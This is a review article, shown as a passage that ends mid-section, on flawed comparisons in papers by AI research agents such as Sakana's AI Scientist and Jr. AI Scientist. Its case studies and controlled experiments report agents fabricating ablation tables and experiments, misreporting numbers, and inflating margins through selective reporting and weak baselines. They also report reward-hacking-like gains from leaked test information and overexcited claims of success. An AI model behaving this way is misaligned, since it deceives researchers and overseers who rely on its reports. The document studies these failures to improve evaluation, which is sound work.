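# Inflated comparisons and weak baselines in papers written by AI research agents

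## How research agents produce papers and what a fair comparison requires

An AI research agent is a system built on a large language model that plans a study, codes and runs the experiments, and writes the paper, with little or no human help. Most of the work so far is in machine learning, where the whole study can be done on a computer. A typical paper proposes a change to an existing method, runs the old and new versions on the same test, and reports that the new one scores higher. The existing or simpler method is the baseline, and the difference the paper reports between the two scores is the reported margin. Readers have little besides this margin to judge whether the idea works. People who have checked such papers have repeatedly found margins that came more from how the comparison was set up than from the idea. They have also found numbers that the experiment logs do not support,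 and "new" ideas that were already in the literature.

The AI Scientist was the first system to handle the whole process of producing a paper. The Tokyo company Sakana AI released it in August 2024 with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. Its developers have published the code, the prompts and three papers about it. Outsiders have tested it, among them Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*.

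### The first version, step by step

A run begins with a template that people write. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe a template with a small working experiment (for instance, code that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare), a plotting script and an empty paper skeleton. They built one template on diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise, one on small language models, and one on "grokking", the sudden jump in accuracy that some networks show long after memorizing their training data.

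The language model reads the template code and proposes about fifty research ideas per run. Each idea comes with an experimental plan and the model's own ratings, from 1 to 10, for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. To check novelty, the model searches Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, for up to ten rounds, reads the abstracts of the top ten results each time, and then declares the idea novel or not. The developers instructed the model to be a harsh critic, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 passed 49 of its 51 ideas on diffusion, and GPT-4o passed all 51 of its ideas on grokking. The model is judging its own proposals from abstracts alone, so it can easily miss a known technique that is described in another paper's methods section or goes by another name.

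For each surviving idea, a coding assistant called Aider plans up to five experiments and edits the template to run them. When the code crashes or exceeds the two-hour limit, Aider receives the error message and can try up to four times to fix the code. After each experiment, it takes notes and uses the result to revise the plan for the next one. It then fills in the paper skeleton section by section from the notes and figures, having been instructed to use only real results, and runs up to twenty more search rounds to find citations. Finally, a separately prompted language model reviews the paper as a conference referee would. The whole process costs about $15 per paper.

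The template settled most of the comparison in advance. People had already written and run the baseline, and the prompt included its scores with the remark that "you do not need to re-run it". This helped because the baseline worked and the new method started from the same code and data. But the baseline stayed fixed while the agent ran up to five experiments on the new idea, revising each one after seeing the results of the last. The agent also had to program any rival method that wasn't in the template.

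When Sakana AI announced the system, it listed "unfair comparisons to baselines, leading to misleading results" among the shortcomings. Lu and colleagues wrote that the system ran so few experiments per idea that it could hardly control for the number of parameters, the amount of computation or the running time, and that this often led to deceptive or inaccurate conclusions. When the agent changed a metric such as the loss function, it sometimes still compared the new figure with the baseline's old one. They advised readers to treat the papers as hints of promising ideas to follow up.

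### What changed in 2025 and 2026

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the topic-specific template, so the agent writes its own baseline code. It works in four stages. It first gets a simple prototype to run, then tunes the hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before training starts. In the third stage it builds the research idea on top of the tuned code, and in the fourth it runs ablations, which are experiments that remove or alter one component at a time to see what each contributes.

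Each stage is a tree search in which a node is one experiment script and its results. The system picks several nodes at a time, debugs the broken ones, tries to improve the working ones, and runs the new scripts in parallel. A language model then chooses the best node, using criteria such as performance metrics, training curves and plot quality, and that node seeds the next stage. The first stage is limited to 21 nodes and each of the others to 12. When a stage ends, the system repeats the best experiment with several new random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights) and computes a mean and a standard deviation.

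This change had mixed effects on the fairness of comparisons. The second version tunes its baseline, which the first never did, and repeats runs, but no person now vouches for the baseline. The tuning stage ends once the training curves converge and the code runs on at least two datasets, even if the baseline falls short of the score other researchers have published for the same method. The third stage's budget then goes to the new idea, which can therefore be refined for another round without its baseline.

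There is some dispute about how completely the template was removed. In *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*, the blogger lovkush read the released code and found that the prompt for generating ideas still asks for proposals that start "from the provided codebase". That codebase appears to be generic, though, loading data and training a network without setting up a particular research question. lovkush also quotes a note on the project's GitHub page that version 2 does not necessarily write better papers than version 1, especially where a strong template exists.

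In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026, Lu, Lu and colleagues present the two designs as template-based and template-free modes of one system. The template-free mode now uses newer models. OpenAI's o3 proposes ideas and criticizes code, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code. The researchers helped select the three papers they submitted to a workshop. They filtered outputs at each stage, checking among other things that the code implemented the idea correctly. According to the 2025 paper by Yamada and colleagues, the last step was to run the system several times on each chosen idea, with different seeds, and submit the best manuscript from each batch. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce one paper that survives peer review, and did not measure how often it does so.

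### What makes a comparison fair

Machine-learning researchers had worked out the standards for such comparisons before research agents existed, mostly because people break them too. A comparison of a new method with a baseline is fair when it meets five conditions:

- Both methods use the same data, the same split into training and test sets, and the same metric.
- The baseline is current and correctly implemented.
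- Both methods get equal tuning and equal compute.
- Each method runs with several random seeds, and the paper gives the average and the spread.
- The paper discloses all the runs, including the ones that went badly.

The third condition gets the most attention in the methodological literature. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) defines a fair model comparison as one that gives every model the same tuning and computational budget and uses no subpar baselines. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a baseline strong when it has been tuned with at least as much care and compute as the proposed method, and asks authors to state the tuning budget. The reporting standards in *REFORMS* (2023) warn that a baseline may be weak, and the new method's apparent benefit misleading, if the two were chosen by different model-selection procedures. A comparison rigged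 in the baseline's favour can also hide a good method, but few authors have a motive to do that.

It is often unclear which method is the best available, so a current baseline is harder to define than an equal comparison. A new method can also beat a respectable competitor and still lose to something much simpler. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) therefore recommends comparing against simple established algorithms, competitive alternatives and, in most cases, a random baseline. For an algorithm that tunes hyperparameters, one simple but demanding test is to compare it with random search given two, four or ten times the budget.

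The first AI Scientist's language-modelling template ran three seeds on the Shakespeare data but only one on each of its two larger datasets, so nobody could tell a small gain on those two from noise. Yet the diffusion paper that Lu and colleagues examined most closely included the results of every experiment the agent had run. They listed this as a fault because standard papers do not present intermediate results, but it helps readers judge the margin of improvement.

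### Four parts of a reported margin

When a comparison falls short of these conditions, the reported margin mixes several quantities:

reported margin = true gain + baseline shortfall + selection + luck

The true gain is the new method's average score over many seeds minus the average score of a properly implemented and tuned baseline. Baseline shortfall is how much lower the baseline the authors ran scores than that proper baseline. Selection is the upward bias from trying many variants and reporting the highest score. Luck is the remaining chance variation in the particular runs, which can shrink or widen the margin and averages out to zero.

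Suppose an agent runs the baseline once, then tries 20 variants of a new idea, all with the same true average score as the baseline, and reports the best. Scores vary from run to run in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant should therefore beat the single baseline run by about 1.87 × 0.5 ≈ 0.93 points on average, entirely because the agent selected the best of 20 results.

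The agent also does not need luck to get a positive result. The 20 variants and the baseline are in effect 21 interchangeable draws, so the baseline scores highest only once in 21 times. In the other 95 per cent of cases, the agent has an improvement to report.

If poor tuning leaves the baseline one point below what it could reach, the expected margin rises to 1.93 points. The table also shows two ways to repair the comparison.

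| What the agent does (true gain zero throughout) | Expected margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Runs one variant and a well-tuned baseline once each | 0 |
| Reports the best of 20 variants against one run of a well-tuned baseline | 0.93 |
| Does the same with a baseline left one point short | 1.93 |
| Re-runs the winner and the weak baseline on new seeds, and reports only those runs | 1.00 |
| Re-runs both on new seeds after tuning the baseline properly | 0 |

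New seeds remove the selection bias because the new scores played no part in choosing the winner, but they don't restore the point that the baseline lost to bad tuning. More repeats shrink the error bars around the margin of 1.00, which makes the result look more solid even though the whole margin still comes from that tuning. The repeat runs in the second AI Scientist therefore help with selection and luck, provided that the paper reports their average and leaves out the score that won the search, but they cannot correct a baseline that the agent built badly.

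Real experiments are messier than this example. Variants of one idea share most of their code and are usually tested on the same data, so their scores tend to move together, which makes the selection bias smaller than 0.93. Some variants are also better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. And if the agent chose its winner by test-set score, retraining with new seeds will not remove any advantage that came from the quirks of that test set. Searching through variants is a good way to improve a method, but reporting the same score that picked the winner introduces bias. Because this bias grows with the number of attempts, *Show Your Work* (2019) holds that a claim about which model performs best must take into account the number of hyperparameter trials behind it. Selective reporting is the general name for running many variants, datasets or metrics and reporting only those that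 look best.

A one-point shortfall is also plausible. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021), a study of image classification with little training data, found that a carefully tuned standard baseline beat the baselines in several earlier papers by large margins. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) points out that researchers acting in good faith can easily handicap a baseline by accident, and that the least careful experiments take the least effort and tend to give the most impressive results. This should worry anyone who runs a cheap system that produces hundreds of papers.

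### Three flaws and their possible causes

Most of the faults that evaluators find in agents' papers are of three kinds. The developers found early signs of all three when they read the 2024 papers themselves.

A baseline is weak if it is missing, outdated, wrongly implemented, not re-run, or given less tuning or compute than the new method. One of the 2024 papers reported strong results for a language model with a "style adapter" in every layer. Lu and colleagues suspected that the method worked partly because it added parameters that the baseline lacked.

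Papers can misreport results in several ways. Fabrication means reporting a result that no experiment produced. An early version of the writing prompt told the AI Scientist always to include ablation studies, and it sometimes invented an entire table when it had run none. The developers addressed this by telling it to include only results it had directly observed. Misattribution means reporting a real number as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. A paper can also describe a real number falsely, as when the diffusion paper presented an increase in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". Finding these problems requires an integrity audit, which checks the paper against the code, logs and result files behind it. The developers did a small audit of the diffusion paper and found that its main table matched the logs exactly.

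A paper overstates its novelty when it presents a known idea as new. The diffusion paper proposed a network with separate "global" and "local" branches, and the model that came up with the idea rated its novelty 8 out of 10. After reading the code, the developers thought the network resembled a mixture of experts, a design already common in large language models. They also noted that language models tend to overrate their own ideas.

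Any of these flaws can have more than one cause. One is a capability limit, which means the agent cannot do a step correctly, whatever it is rewarded for. Another is optimization pressure, which is selection for a score through training, search within a run or filtering of outputs. It favours whatever raises the score. When the agent raises the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the measure, this is usually called reward hacking. The agent may also have copied a bad habit from the human papers in its training data.

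These can be very hard to tell apart in a single case. Lu and colleagues report that, on the language-modelling template, a few of the agent's ideas leaked information about future text into a model that was supposed to predict that text, which improved the scores. The leak may have begun as an ordinary programming mistake. But an agent that revises its code after seeing the results has much more reason to look for a bug that worsens the score than for one that improves it.

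## Case studies of individual systems

The simplest way to check a research agent is to install it, run it a few times and read everything it produces, including the code. The samples are small, but an evaluator can trace a wrong result from the line of code that caused it to the claim in the finished paper. The published cases range from 2024 models that often could not get their code to work to 2026 agents that handled all the engineering, and the faults in their comparisons changed over that period.

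### The first AI Scientist, tested from outside

Beel and colleagues, who research recommender systems, asked the original, template-based AI Scientist to reduce the energy these systems use. Their template was a small program that predicts how people will rate films. It trained on MovieLens-100k, a public set of 100,000 ratings, and was scored on its prediction error. The language model was the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The evaluators supplied two starting ideas, and the system came up with ten more.

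Five of the twelve experiments failed because the system could not fix its own coding errors. It often cycled through faulty versions of the same program. The other seven became manuscripts of six to eight pages, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers, including hyperparameters and performance scores. None gave confidence intervals or significance tests. In one manuscript the system claimed its algorithm was energy-efficient because the prediction error fell and training took 115 seconds instead of 116. It did not discuss whether a one-second difference was meaningful, or mention that memory use had gone up.

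The system labelled all twelve ideas novel, including micro-batching, a long-established way of training a model on small groups of examples at a time. The label was not automatic, since the system had occasionally rejected an idea in earlier trial runs. But it also passed e-fold cross-validation, even though Semantic Scholar, the search engine it uses, lists papers on exactly that term.

### An advantage that could not exist

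The e-fold idea also led to the clearest faulty comparison in the study. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data. It splits the data into k parts, trains the model k times, each time holding out a different part for testing, and averages the test scores. This takes a lot of computation, because ten parts require ten rounds of training. E-fold cross-validation tries to save energy by choosing a smaller number of rounds, e, that still gives a reliable estimate. It changes only how researchers measure a model. At best, it matches the k-fold estimate while using less energy.

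The agent planned to try e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept e at 2, so it never compared the settings. The agent also failed to re-run the k-fold baseline. The results still made e-fold appear to perform better, which Beel and colleagues call an impossible outcome.

Evaluators seldom know a new method's true gain in advance, but here they knew it was zero, so the entire reported margin must have come from how the agent set up the comparison. Selection probably contributed little. The agent added 818 characters of code in its first round and the program's length did not change in the next four, so there is no sign that it tried many versions and kept the luckiest.

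A likelier explanation is a programming mistake combined with the AI Scientist's standard instruction that the agent need not re-run the baseline. The instruction is reasonable when the new method and the baseline are tested the same way. E-fold cross-validation changes the test, so an agent that follows the instruction compares numbers from two different procedures. The system wrote up the result, although a competent student would have noticed that it made no sense and gone back to the code.

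Some weaknesses in these manuscripts came from the evaluators' set-up. Beel and colleagues acknowledge that every experiment used one small dataset because the template contained only one. The template also measured prediction error, which may be why the system presented lower error as evidence of energy efficiency. The two starting ideas were not new, yet the evaluators had entered a novelty rating of 7 out of 10 for e-fold. They saw no sign that these ratings affected anything. The template cannot explain the parameter stuck at 2 or the invented numbers.

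Later in 2025, Papoyan, a student at the University of Siegen, where Beel works, repeated the test for a course project. *AI Scientist in Practice* used the same language model, dataset and kind of rating predictor. Three of eight experiments failed. Papoyan checked five of the system's ideas and found that all were already known, though the system had labelled four of them novel. None of the five finished papers had error bars or repeated runs with different seeds. In one, the system tried several strengths of a standard penalty that keeps models simple, and reported that 0.1 worked best. Choosing the best of several values is a small-scale form of selection, and without repeated runs a reader cannot tell how much of the gain comes from it.

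This replication shows that the results hold under nearly the same conditions, but not that they would hold with another template or in another field. Papoyan also judged novelty from general knowledge, without a systematic literature search. Both studies used a model from the spring of 2024, so as measures of skill they are now mainly of historical interest. The crashes in particular are weak evidence about current agents.

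### Four attempts with the models of 2025

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave their agents much more freedom. Six agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas, planned experiments and judged the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the papers. The agents had no template, so they had to choose and build their own baselines. Four ideas reached the experiment stage, and only one became a paper.

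| Idea | What became of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Game-playing agents that learn to communicate with unfamiliar partners | None: the coding agent kept returning to an abandoned software library and wrote only a simplified skeleton |
| Tree search for planning in an unpredictable environment | The agent replaced the tree search with something simpler, and both the new method and the baseline got a perfect score on a test that was too easy |
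| A "world model", which learns to predict an environment, trained to match what an image-recognition model perceives instead of raw pixels | The baseline scored 95 per cent below published results |
| Detecting "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safety training, by how inconsistent its answers are | The method lost to simpler detectors, and the agents wrote a paper about why it failed |

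Trehan and Chopra identified six recurring failures in these attempts. The models fell back on outdated defaults from their training data. They drifted to simpler implementations when the planned one proved difficult, and they lost track of earlier decisions. They declared success despite obvious failure. They also lacked practical knowledge of the field and showed poor judgment in designing experiments.

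In the third attempt, several of these problems ruined a baseline. The research agent needed Dreamer, a well-known method that trains an agent inside a learned world model. Instead of using the original code, it rebuilt Dreamer in a different programming framework. It then trained this version on fixed recordings of random behaviour, although Dreamer has to collect new experience as it learns. Another bug replaced the real rewards with zeros. The rebuilt Dreamer scored 95 per cent below established benchmarks, and the research agent tested its hypothesis anyway. The new method also failed, because one line of code cut off the training signal it depended on.

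A separate evaluation agent in the pipeline caught this problem. It rated the implementation's fidelity "Low" and concluded that the experiment could not test the hypothesis. A 95 per cent shortfall is easy to spot once someone looks up the published score, but a baseline that falls one or two points short for a similar reason looks normal, and a modest improvement over it looks like a typical paper's result.

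The failure that Trehan and Chopra call "overexcitement" bears more directly on what gets reported. Even when results were plainly broken, the models picked out positive indicators and announced success. In drafts, Claude Code called the work "the first ever paper" in an area or claimed "seminal contributions", whatever the experiments had found. According to Trehan and Chopra, part of the problem was that the evaluating agent relied on the coding agent's reports about its own work and did not check the raw logs, so an overly favourable report would bias everything based on it.

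They think the deeper cause is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people like. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The pipeline, as designed, would have passed on an overoptimistic report whether the optimism came from training, the style of published papers or a misread log.

The jailbreak paper got into Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. The agents had begun with a method they expected to work. When it didn't, the agent in charge of revisions changed the question to why it failed. Weak baselines are less of a concern for a negative result like this, since a detector that loses even to simple baselines would hardly do better against strong ones. The risk is instead that the method may have failed only because the agent implemented it badly or tested an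 unusual version. Two of the three AI reviewers pointed out that the paper covered only one variant of the technique.

The paper's restraint also came partly from people. Degenerate output went unnoticed until a person stepped in, and one of the two rounds of joint editing with Claude Code was meant to tone down overoptimistic claims. The published text is therefore a poor guide to what the agents would have claimed on their own. Trehan and Chopra did not count how often each failure occurred, and counts from only four ideas would not have meant much.

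### A system that runs until it beats the baseline

One way to avoid a badly built baseline is to give the agent a good one. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its working code and tries to improve on the method. Claude Code did the programming. The team used three papers, with the original authors' permission. Two were about recognizing images that belong to none of the categories a model knows, and the third was about telling whether a text was in a language model's training data.

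Once the system has a first working version of an idea, it makes up to 50 attempts to improve it. It stops when a version runs without errors and scores higher than the baseline, which is the condition for moving on to the paper.

Suppose, as in the previous section, that no variant is truly better than the baseline and that all scores vary independently by chance. The baseline score would be the highest of the 51 scores only once in 51 times, so the loop would find an "improvement" in 98 per cent of cases. Since the loop stops at the first success rather than the best, its average margin over the baseline would be about 0.9 standard deviations, roughly half of what an agent gets by picking the best of 20.

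The real loop was much less permissive, partly because its variants were so alike. Miyai and colleagues tried about ten ideas for each baseline paper, and one worked. They filtered out some of the others by hand, and the rest failed to beat the baseline. They acknowledge that some of the successes may be due to chance and might not carry over to other datasets.

Miyai and colleagues submitted papers from an earlier version of their system to Agents4Science, which used AI reviewers and rejected the papers. One paper reported an increase from 0.913 to 0.919 in AUROC, a measure of how well a detector separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test used only 100 to 500 images and the paper gave no error bars, so a gain that small could well be noise. The reviewers also objected that the papers compared the new method only with the baseline it had started from. Miyai and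 colleagues agreed, writing that autonomous systems still could not choose other methods and reproduce them accurately, and that a person would have to do it.

#### Gains from invalid code

The loop also produced improvements that were not real. The most instructive example is from an image-recognition task where a model has to tell familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones. By convention, the test code processes images in batches that contain either only familiar images or only unfamiliar ones. The agent wrote a method that adjusted each image's score using the average and spread of its batch, so the score depended on other images that had the same correct answer. In real use, nobody would have sorted the images beforehand.

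Miyai and colleagues attribute this to the agent's lack of expertise, since a specialist would have known the convention and seen the problem at once. But they also report that the system often arrived at such solutions over many attempts to raise performance, so the search itself probably contributed. The loop discards mistakes that lower the score and keeps those that raise it, as happened with the leaks on the first AI Scientist's language-modelling template. The developers expect the problem to persist even as coding agents improve.

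None of the three papers they released relied on a leak of this kind, according to their own check of the code. One author, an expert on the baseline, had chosen each paper from six candidates after inspecting the code and results. A user without that expertise would have had trouble doing the same.

#### Experiments that never happened

An AI reviewer comments on the draft and the writing agent revises it. When the reviewer complained that there were too few ablation studies, the agent often invented some, and the review score went up. The developers told the agent in capital letters not to invent data, and also gave it a well-organized summary of the real results with a detailed description of each experiment. The summary helped more. Without enough real information, the agent tended to fabricate even when told not to.

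The two measures together did not eliminate the problem. Two of the three released papers describe additional experiments that nobody ran. These appear in the supporting analysis, which readers are less likely to check than the main results. The third paper's abstract presents "multi-scale deviation analysis" as part of the new method, but in the code it was an optional component that the experiment did not use.

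The developers' prompts may cause some of the exaggeration. In the feedback step, the model must compare the draft with the result files and report discrepancies, but "Instead of flagging claims as overstated", it must suggest how to make them more compelling. When a reviewer asks for an experiment that does not exist, the revising agent must first try to present the gap as a strength or a deliberate choice. The prompts also forbid a limitations section. A person who wrote papers under these rules would probably oversell them too, so the tone of the drafts is weak evidence of what the model would do without them.

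The review scores were a poor guide to accuracy. For one of the baseline papers, the developers released a manuscript that had received a score of 6 from DeepReviewer, a language model trained to review papers. Two other manuscripts on the same baseline had scored 6.25 and 6.5, but the developers found more false numbers and claims in them than in the one they released. Although this comparison covers only three manuscripts, it fits with the fabricated ablations, which also raised the score.

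### Two unpublished questions

The most recent case is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues introduce the "shadow evaluation." They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the researchers who wrote that paper to review the result. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

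The test used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in an open-source framework called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for graphics processors, full access to the web and AI reviewers to consult. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and, in contrast to the crashes at Siegen, fixed nearly every technical problem without help. The original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

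Both reviewers complained about poorly motivated experiments and nearly unreadable prose, but neither accused the agents of inventing results. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant reward hacking when they read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed. Before the runs, seven of twelve collaborators had predicted that at least one agent would report results selectively, and six had predicted fabricated results. Instead, the agents began with the more marketable claims and dropped them as the evidence came in.

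Subagents, to which the main agent delegated tasks, invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent had been told to double-check their work and caught all five. This is evidence that checking works, but also that the tendency to misreport results had not disappeared.

#### The equal-budget test

One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits, such as cheerfulness or caution, by changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The rival approach, activation steering, alters the model's internal signals while it runs. The task instructions described steering as "flawed for a variety of reasons" and specified a method based on weights. This wording encouraged the agent to find that changing weights works better.

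After an AI reviewer rejected its first draft with a score of 3 out of 10, the agent ran stronger follow-up experiments. When it gave a rival steering method the same training budget as its own weight-based method, the reported advantage disappeared, which overturned the paper's main claim. In the final version, the agent acknowledged that its method was no better when both had equal capacity.

As in Jr. AI Scientist, a critical review prompted the change, but the agent in the 2026 study ran the experiment, whereas the one in Jr. AI Scientist made one up. The 2026 model was newer and perhaps better trained in this respect, but the two agents also had different options. The writing agent in Jr. AI Scientist worked from finished results and could not order new experiments, so it could only admit the gap or invent results. The agent in the 2026 study still had processors and time available.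 Neither study can separate these explanations, but the second explanation suggests the simple precaution of letting the agent that receives the criticism run experiments.

When the 2026 agents faced a serious objection, they usually narrowed the claim and added caveats until they could defend it, instead of fixing the experiment.

#### A rebuilt rival and a hasty negative

The other question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. The agent was supposed to use signals from inside the model to design an alarm that sounds when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the model less accurate. It considered six approaches, ruled them all out within fourteen hours, and spent much of the remaining time on a paper arguing that such signals do not help. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of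 a few signals does not show that all of them fail.

The paper also recommended a simpler alarm and reported that it beat two published methods, Detectron and D3M. Nguyen asked why the agent had written its own version of D3M when the original code was public, and whether the two versions performed alike. Without that check, nobody knows how much of the margin over D3M comes from the agent's version. The comparison also covered only artificially altered data. On real changes in the data, the recommended alarm's AUROC dropped from 0.76 to 0.60, and the agent did not test Detectron or D3M on those changes.

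The run passed the search for reward hacking but still produced a doubtful baseline. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for agents that hid or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. This agent did not hide that it had rebuilt D3M, and its final self-review had raised the issue of relying on reimplementations. A log review for deception will not flag an unfair comparison if the agent reports everything it did.

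Some of the collaborators disagreed with the verdict on reward hacking, arguing that settling early on a negative result was itself something like reward hacking. The agents had to submit a paper, and a thorough negative result is an easy way to meet that requirement. Kirgis and colleagues replied that they would count a paper as reward hacking only if it tricked its reviewer into a high score with a marketable but unsupported claim. The verdict is easier to defend by that standard, since the agents had given up their marketable claims for negative results. One lenient AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The other AI reviewers were far less favourable, and the original authors rejected both papers.

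Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition, though. Under the usual, broader one, it also depends on what the agent was optimizing for. An agent optimizing for apparent success will inflate its margins, while one optimizing mainly for a finished paper that nobody can call dishonest may give up early and hedge every sentence, which is close to what both reviewers described. Based on the logs, poor judgment explains this behavior equally well, since the agents left more than half of their model credits unspent and seemed to estimate poorly how much they could still do in the time left.

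#### What two runs can establish

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table-data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex framework. Like the first agent, it registered its hypotheses in advance, reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one, and ran experiments too small to settle the question. The behaviour is therefore not limited to one company's model.

All the agents knew they were being evaluated, because their instructions specified which review form the graders would use. They may be less scrupulous when nobody is grading them. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Either could have lowered the scores, although the agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace,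 and they list this as a possible bias. It might make them harsher about the quality of the research, but it gives them no obvious reason to overlook cheating.

The larger problem is that there were only two runs. If half of all such runs involved reward hacking, two in a row would still be clean a quarter of the time. The older figures are hardly more precise. The first Siegen study found four faulty manuscripts out of seven, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18 to 90 per cent, and all seven came from one template and one model.

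A single well-documented run can still refute a general claim. The e-fold case shows that an agent can report an advantage where none is possible, even with no sign that it searched for a good result. The equal-budget test shows that an agent can overturn its own headline result when the evidence contradicts it, so inflated margins are not inevitable. Measuring how common either outcome is requires far more papers. *Into the Unknown* (2026), for example, examined 135 submissions from nine agents and found that 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence.

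## Controlled experiments on selective reporting

An evaluator can learn how often a flaw occurs by reading more papers, but finding its cause requires running the same system many times, changing one feature of the task, and checking whether the system's choices change. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) did this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* for four flaws that can make a method look better than it is: choosing easy benchmarks (the datasets on which researchers compare methods), letting test data leak into training, reporting only the more flattering metric, and deciding which experiment to report after seeing the test results.

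The experiments tested two open-source systems. One was the second version of the AI Scientist, with OpenAI's o3-mini writing the code because Anthropic was retiring the original coding model. The other was Agent Laboratory, which reviews the literature, plans and runs experiments, and writes a report, with or without human supervision.

### An invented task

Luo and colleagues made up a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, because a language model has probably read about any well-known benchmark during training. A high score on such a benchmark may come from memorization, and a model may choose one dataset over another because that name appeared more often in its training data. In the made-up task, each example is a row of coloured shapes that is accepted or rejected under a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares.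 The experimenters controlled the difficulty, since adding conditions, adding symbols or lengthening the rows makes the task harder.

If two sets of runs differ in only one feature and the system's choices differ by more than chance would explain, that feature caused the difference. But the rates don't apply to real papers, because they depend on this artificial task and the wording of the prompts.

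### Easy benchmarks

For the benchmark test, Luo and colleagues built 20 datasets in five tiers of difficulty, gave each a random five-letter name, and shuffled the list for every run. The prompt asked the system to choose four datasets. Each system ran 1,000 times with a best previous accuracy for each dataset in the prompt and 1,000 times without. The experimenters had set these accuracies higher for the easier datasets. A system that ignored difficulty would draw about a fifth of its choices from each tier.

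Without the scores, the AI Scientist came close to that, with 18.0 per cent of its choices in the easiest tier and 23.3 per cent in the hardest. With the scores, the easiest tier's share rose to 47.1 per cent. Only about a third of the runs named any benchmarks (350 with scores and 308 without). These runs stopped at the idea stage, before the system had any results of its own, so it must have been responding to the scores in the prompt.

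This preference for easier datasets raises the accuracy a paper can report, but not necessarily its lead over the baseline. If the best previous accuracy is 95 per cent, a new method can gain at most five points, while a harder dataset leaves far more room for improvement.

The prompt's request to explain how the system's choices "align with your algorithm's strengths" may also have encouraged it, since a person might well read that as permission to pick datasets where methods do well. Both versions of the prompt contained this request, so it can't explain the difference by itself. But deleting every mention of the previous scores presumably also deleted the instruction to beat them, so the two versions would have differed in more than one way.

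Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy or hard datasets. It usually picked the first four benchmarks on the list, doing so in 82.4 per cent of the 945 runs that chose benchmarks with the scores present and in 79.6 per cent of runs without the scores. Choosing four of the 20 at random would produce the first four once in 4,845 runs on average. This selection is careless, but it doesn't favour the new method because the list was in random order.

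### Data leakage

To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels in the validation and test sets, and in half the runs they did the same to the training set. They did not tell the systems. A model that has learned the true rule perfectly will get every flipped test example wrong, so it will score 70 per cent when 30 per cent of the test labels are flipped. A score well above that suggests that the system trained on the test labels.

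Each system ran 20 times. Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, scoring 71 per cent against a ceiling of 70. The AI Scientist exceeded it five times, once by 0.3 points and four times with scores between 97 and 100 per cent. In these cases the systems had tested on a subset of the data or on new data they had generated themselves, and there was no leakage. Some of the papers did not mention the change in test data.

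Using synthetic data instead makes the comparison about as unfair as leakage does. The prompt supplied a baseline of 70 per cent for the noisy data. A system that scores 100 per cent on clean data it generated itself seems to beat that baseline by 30 points, but the two scores come from different tests. Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback favours quick ways to a high score. But convenience may be enough to explain the substitution. Agent Laboratory's logs record faster training or prototyping as the reason for one synthetic dataset, on which its method scored only 66 per cent.

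The published summary of a talk by Kasirzadeh (2025), *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, states that the systems peek at test data during training, but the paper's own results contradict this. However, 20 runs without leakage are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent, and a system that leaked test data into a poor model could have scored below the ceiling.

### Choice of metric

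With familiar metrics there is often a good reason to prefer one, so Luo and colleagues invented two that are equally defensible. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more credit for sequences with more kinds of shape:

shape-weighted accuracy = (sum of C over correctly classified sequences) / (sum of C over all sequences)

Shape-weighted accuracy weights each sequence by the number of different shapes in it, from 1 to 4, and colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. The experimenters then flipped 30 per cent of the test labels on sequences with four shapes, which lowers the shape-weighted score more, or on sequences with four colours, which lowers the colour-weighted score more. For a simple baseline model, the two scores differed by about three points with the first kind of noise and five with the second. A system that picks metrics by their results would report only the higher score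 in each case.

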